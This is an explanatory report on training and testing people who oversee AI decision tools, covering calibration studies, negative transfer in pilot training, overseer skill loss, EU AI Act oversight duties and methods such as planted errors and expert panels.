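*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) separates two things that a reviewer might learn from an AI. The experiment was about calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person rates cells as 70 per cent likely to be cancerous, 70 per cent of those cells are cancerous.

Three hundred novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each, and then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI. The AI was about 94 per cent accurate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see its output in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50 per cent for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected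 probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third saw only a verdict.

Participants began far too confident. Those who saw the cautious probabilities became less extreme, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect). The other two groups hardly changed. The first group had learned a general level of certainty and applied it to every cell, but did not become better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones or at recognising which cells were hard.

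The difference matters a great deal to a reviewer. In the earlier example of Guo and colleagues' measure, a reviewer and an AI disagreed on 100 questions. The reviewer was right on 10 per cent of 60 questions and 80 per cent of the other 40, which is 38 per cent overall.

| What the reviewer believes about her own answers | What she does | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure every time | Always keeps her own answer | 38 |
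| 38% sure every time | Always follows the AI | 62 |
| 10% sure in 60 cases, 80% sure in 40 | Follows the AI in 60 cases | 86 |

The reviewer in the second row is perfectly calibrated. She has learned exactly how often she is right, and so makes 24 more correct decisions. But she now accepts every AI output, so an organisation could get the same result without her. She becomes useful only in the third row, where she knows in which 40 disagreements to keep her own answer. The novices in the blood-cell experiment improved in the same way as the reviewer did between the first and second rows.

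A course could therefore bring a screener's override rate to the right level and leave her no better at choosing which scores to override. The practice experiment with child maltreatment reports is more promising on this point, because the novices' explanations referred to particular facts in the narratives. But nobody studied those novices on the job. The blood-cell test came right after the practice, so even the simpler lesson may not last.

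### Habits that fit the simulator

In November 2001, an Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The pilot pushed the rudder too hard in both directions. It broke off, and the aircraft crashed. Pennings and colleagues recount that US investigators named the airline's simulator training and the design of the rudder system as contributing factors. An unrealistic exercise might have taught pilots to respond aggressively to wake turbulence.

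The experts in their study described other habits that suited the simulator better than the aircraft. Pilots repeatedly practise aborting a take-off within one second of an engine failure. According to one account, 90 per cent of pilots who had a tyre burst during take-off also aborted, although the weakened brakes could not stop the aircraft before the end of the runway. A course for screeners could create a similar reflex if every planted error were a score that was too low. Trainees could do well by sending an investigator whenever anything seemed odd, and might keep doing so at work.

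In another example, trainees practised preparing a drug by using a salt solution, which one person could prepare in time. The real drug takes about 15 ampoules and several people to prepare, and in a real emergency one person could not manage. Exercises for reviewers have the same weakness if a trainee can write "I would check the file" instead of checking it, because she never finds out that checking takes six minutes or that she will be tempted to skip it when she has four.

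One pilot had learned to rescue a late landing in the simulator by keeping the engines' power on. The landings went well, so nobody corrected him. He later discovered that if a real aircraft bounced with the power still on, it could start flying again. Pennings and colleagues advise instructors to correct bad technique even when the result is good. This is also sound advice for anyone who grades reviewers' overrides of an AI by their outcomes.

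These accounts are from memory, and the experts agreed that their field seldom measures the effects of training. Researchers at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research tested two of the worries and found little measurable harm. In *Negative Transfer of Training* (2023), instructors told 19 commercial pilots not to respond to events such as a ground-proximity warning, while 19 others trained without these events. The two groups later handled similar events about equally well, although 32 per cent of the pilots said they had been confused during the test and that the training had influenced their decisions.

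In the other study, also called *Negative transfer of training*, 40 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall. Half of them had to fly past the alarms to get into the stall, which some experts feared would teach them to ignore alarms. When a real surprise came, this half felt more time pressure than the others but performed about as well, and may have become better at recognising a stall. Neither study was large, and both tested pilots in a simulator soon after training, so they don't rule out harm that appears later or only under real danger.

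Negative transfer is most likely when two tasks look alike but differ in some essential way, as when a pilot moves to an aircraft with a similar cockpit but slightly different procedures. A new version of a risk model can create the same problem. Screeners could reasonably discount some scores from the AFST's first version, because those scores might only predict another phone call. That reason no longer applied once the county dropped that prediction, so screeners who kept discounting scores because of it would be misapplying what they had learned.

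### What months of reviewing may do to reviewers

Reviewers may lose skills on the job even if their training carries over well at first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the attention and skill that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and that current products make this worse. They want developers to take the needs of the people overseeing agents as seriously as the agents' abilities, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills.

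The evidence in this position paper is narrower than its conclusion. The idea goes back to 1983, when Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when they have to take over. Much of the newer evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. They also describe work closer to reviewing, in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. This shows that reviewers take shortcuts, but not that they took fewer before they began to supervise agents.

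Other studies found that people performed worse after using AI. According to He and colleagues' review, students who had used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to mathematics problems did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library later understood the library less well, particularly if they had let the AI do the writing or debugging. The lung-scan trainees, who improved, still had to look at each scan and decide. A reviewer who must read the case before answering may therefore keep more of her skill than one who only presses "approve", but none of these studies tested this on reviewers over months.

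### Measuring change over time

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) offer a way to test such claims. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to see with invented results for four groups of reviewers after six months.

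| Reviewers' experience | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 70% |
| Have the AI today for the first time | 78% |
| Have had the AI all along | 74% |
| Had the AI until yesterday and lost it today | 65% |

The immediate effect is the gain from having the AI for the first time, here 8 points (78 − 70). The habituation effect is the change from being used to it, here a loss of 4 points (74 − 78). Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 4 points (74 − 70). The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, here a loss of 5 points (65 − 70). If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the skilling effect should be negative. In He and colleagues' second experiment, the corresponding figure was a gain of 9.9 points after only 15 scans.

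To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the AI throughout, give others no AI, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead decide at random, for each case, whether a person sees the AI's output. In the example, such a trial might compare 74 per cent with 65 per cent and report a gain of 9 points. The true gain over never having the AI is 4 points, and the other 5 are the reviewers' lost skill counted as a benefit of the AI.

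The Colorado trial may have a version of this problem, since the same workers handled families with and without scores. The trial would have overstated the tool's benefit if seeing scores made workers less careful with the other families, and understated it if the scores taught them something about risk that they applied to those families.

A county could adapt the staggered starts to training. In the sixth month, it could compare screeners who took the course in the first month, screeners who took it in the fifth, and screeners who had not yet taken it. If the first group had slipped back to the level of the untrained screeners, the county would know to repeat the course, provided it had a trustworthy way to score their decisions. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same. If the county replaced its model in the third month, the first group would have trained on the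 old version and the second on the new one, so a gap between them could reflect the change of model instead of fading skills.

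## How an organisation can test its reviewers without an answer key

A county in Pennsylvania can decide whether to test its screeners. In the European Union, organisations that use AI for certain consequential decisions will soon have legal duties concerning the people who oversee it. The AI Act calls these uses "high-risk", and they include recruitment, some uses in education and the management of migration.

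### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides the duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

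The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support. Neither article specifies what the training should contain or how to check that it worked.

All providers and deployers also have a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the use is high-risk. They originally had to ensure it, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires only that they take measures to support it. They need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, so an employer could apparently comply by offering a course without testing anyone. Enforcement of this duty began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

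As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that the Act gives providers limited guidance on how to meet its requirements. Technical standards should fill some of this gap, but they are late. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that their development was still causing concern in late November.

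*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether the overseers have received training, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and overrule them correctly. A checklist is cheap, but it can confirm that a course took place without showing that oversight works. Such tests of overseers at work cost more, and an organisation might have to repeat them whenever the model or the staff change.

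A checklist might also accept a warning alone as protection against automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Berlin simulator experiments support their argument, since most students who had only been warned missed the first fault that the aid failed to report.

But Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be hard to prove in court. Awareness is a state of mind, a single decision is rarely enough evidence of bias, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. In one of their examples, the provider of a recruitment system treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer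 may still judge the shortlist fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's rule. If she accepts it, there is no agreed answer to whether she made a mistake.

Measures against automation bias could lead people to reject too many outputs. If a test counted only wrongly accepted outputs, someone who rejected everything would get full marks.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to mix outputs known to be wrong with ordinary ones, then count how many of each the reviewer rejects. In some jobs, such as checking documents, software can insert an error into the normal queue and withdraw it after the reviewer has decided. A hotline can't ethically show screeners a false score for a real family, so it would have to use simulated cases, and screeners may take more care when they recognise a simulation.

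In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong and asked them to verify its work, but hadn't told them that some scores had been altered.

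The experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors, where catching an error meant disagreeing with the AI's score. They also disagreed with 10 per cent of its correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of errors that were two points out, 41 per cent of those three points out and 55 per cent of those four points out.

Experts often noticed a problem without changing their own rating. They revised 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. Leaving a rating unchanged was not necessarily a failure, because the experts had recorded their ratings before they saw the AI's, and those who had already given the right score had no reason to change it. A test that counted only revised ratings would have missed much of what the experts noticed.

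*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats effective oversight as depending on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her intervention works. A workplace test should therefore record whether the reviewer noticed the error, whether she rejected the output and whether her correction was right.

Planted errors should also vary in kind. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often as objective errors. A test with only false statements would not have shown that they missed omissions too.

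### When errors are rare

A test needs a much higher error rate than the job usually has, or it would take too long. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound outputs. Her employer tests her on 200 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. She then reviews 10,000 outputs at work, where one in 100 is wrong.

| | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 10,000 |
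| Errors among them | 20 | 100 |
| Errors she rejects | 14 | 70 |
| Sound outputs she rejects | 18 | 990 |
| All her rejections | 32 | 1,060 |
| Share of her rejections that are right | 44% | under 7% |
| Override rate | 16% | 10.6% |

She is equally skilled in both columns, but at work more than 93 of every 100 rejections are mistakes. If a colleague rechecks everything she rejects, she will usually hear that the output was fine. Nobody will tell her about the 30 errors she accepted, so she will probably learn to reject fewer outputs.

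Suppose she becomes more reluctant to reject outputs, and now wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of sound ones but catches only 40 per cent of errors. Of her 139 rejections, 40 (29 per cent) are correct. By that measure her record looks about four times better, but she now misses 60 errors instead of 30. She also makes 891 fewer needless rejections, so the change is an improvement only if a missed error does less harm than about 30 needless rejections.

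An override rate is a poor score because nearly all of her overrides at work are false alarms. A colleague who rejected as many sound outputs but caught no errors would have an override rate of 9.9 per cent, close to her 10.6. The employer might instead set a target of 1 per cent because that is how often the AI is wrong, but a reviewer could meet that target by rejecting 100 outputs at random, which would catch one error on average.

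The example assumes that she stays as alert at work as she was in the test. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling items missed a larger share of the targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were rarer. A test in which 10 per cent of outputs are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors the same person catches when only 1 per cent are wrong.

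An organisation could plant errors at a realistic rate during ordinary work, but at one error per 100 outputs, a reviewer would have to check 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 planted errors. A reviewer who caught 14 of those 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from just under 50 to about 85 per cent, which is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers. Combining the results of many reviewers could still show whether those who took a course catch more errors than those who did not.

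### Planting information instead of errors

The main limit of planted errors is that the tester has to be able to recognise them. Dong and colleagues left out errors that experts could identify only with knowledge from outside the video, and cases where the experts did not clearly agree. Including either would have made it hard to say who was right, but leaving them out means that the 44 per cent figure covers only errors that an attentive viewer could verify from the video.

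Planted errors at a hotline would have the same limit. The county could show a screener a score that contradicts a simulated family's file. If she noticed, the county would know that she reads files, but not whether she can use what a caller tells her.

To test that, the county could leave the score correct and plant the information. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) proposes a suitable design, although she developed it to test AI models. It pairs a case verified as sound with a copy that differs in exactly one fact. A reviewer who rejects only the altered copy has responded to that fact, while one who rejects both may just be suspicious.

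At the hotline, actors could record two versions of a call about a family whose records give a 10 per cent risk. In one version, the caller mentions that the children have been asking neighbours for food. On the figures used earlier, this raises the risk to 57 per cent, well past the county's threshold of 30. The model's recommendation is then wrong only because the screener has information the model lacks. Each screener hears one version, chosen at random, because anyone who heard both would notice the difference.

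The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Investigate after hearing about food | Investigate without hearing about food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| After training | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

Before the training, screeners overruled the model almost regardless of what the caller said, but now they mostly do so when they have a reason. The training would seem to have had no effect if you looked only at the calls that mention food.

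Another pair could test whether screeners count the same evidence twice. In only one version, the caller mentions the mother's drug use, which is already in the records behind the score. The mention should change few decisions. If screeners investigate far more often after hearing it, they need to learn what the score already reflects.

This test needs no outcomes for the families, because they are invented. But the county would still need past outcomes or expert judgement to decide how much each remark should matter, such as whether the remark about food justifies a visit. A recorded call is also easier than a real one, because on a real call the screener may learn about the food only if she asks. A live actor who mentions it only in answer to a question could also test whether she asks.

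The designers can plant only the kinds of information they have thought of. A screener who notices something else in the caller's account might overrule the model for a good reason and still lose marks. The county therefore also needs ways to examine decisions on real cases.

### Asking a panel of experts

An organisation can ask several experts what they would have decided in a sample of real cases, then compare their answers with the reviewers' decisions. This can reveal departures from accepted practice. If nine of ten experts would have investigated a report, a screener who closed it should be able to explain why. If the experts split six to four, either decision is defensible, and the county would learn little from marking her against the majority.

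The experts should work separately and without seeing the AI's output. In Dong's study, agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have learned from the AI, but its influence could also make experts agree on a mistake. An organisation that used their revised ratings as an answer key would partly be marking its reviewers on agreement with the AI.

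Even unanimous experts can be wrong. One of the videos taught that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it beforehand. The AI spotted the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. As with novices who resemble experts, a reviewer who agreed with this panel would have made the same error.

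Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In the study of rare-event labelling, pooling judgements usually reduced errors, but in one experiment, when only 10 per cent of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and pooling did not reduce misses. If three independent reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors, a majority vote misses about 65 per cent.

### Reading reviewers' reasons

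Reviewers can also write down why they accepted or rejected an output. Someone who doesn't know how the case turned out can then check whether the facts the reviewers cited are correct, whether the model could already have used them, and whether they bear on the decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier think expert review of such records is the most practical way to establish automation bias in legal proceedings. They also suggest checking time stamps, since a reviewer who accepts an output eight seconds after opening a 40-page file has not read the file. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so an organisation that reviews them once a year would have to keep them longer.

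Written reasons can make poor checking look thorough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks where some of its work had hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have revealed the problem, or misinterpreted the evidence they had. One of them could truthfully have written "I ran the program and it worked" and still missed a defect. Anyone reading such a note should ask what the check would have shown if the output had been wrong.

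Asking for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI would also make accepting its output the easier choice. An organisation can avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whatever the reviewer decides.

### Recording decisions before the AI's output

An organisation can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's output, as Dong's experts did. Comparing their first and final decisions shows how often the AI changes their minds, but not whether they were right to change them.

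With planted errors, however, a reviewer's first decision can help explain why she missed them. Suppose she accepts six of 20 planted errors. If her first answer was right in five of those six cases, she knew enough to reject those five errors but deferred to the AI. If it was wrong in five, she probably lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, and a lesson about automation bias would not help her much.

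As with the estimates of tumour cells, some changes between the first and final decisions may have nothing to do with the AI. An organisation could measure how often this happens by sometimes asking reviewers to reconsider a case without showing them the AI's output.

Deciding first can also change the behaviour the organisation wants to measure. In Schlicker's study of heart sounds, doctors who answered first lost confidence in their own judgement as the AI deteriorated. Other reviewers may put little effort into a first answer because they know help is coming. The results therefore show how people work under this procedure, which may differ from how they work when they see the output from the start.

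### Waiting for independent outcomes

Later outcomes can serve as a check if they come from a source that neither the model nor the reviewers control, as hospital records did in Colorado. Although these outcomes are still proxies, an organisation can use them to compare trained and untrained reviewers, and they can reveal a mistake that reviewers, testers and experts all share.

Outcomes are also slow to arrive, and a county may have replaced its model by the time it has enough data. They are also a poor measure of any one screener's performance. Suppose that 2 per cent of the families a screener leaves alone later have a child in hospital with an injury. If she leaves 500 families alone in a year, the county should expect 10 such cases, but chance could easily produce 7 or 13. A supervisor who praised the screener with 7 cases and retrained the one with 13 might only be responding to luck.
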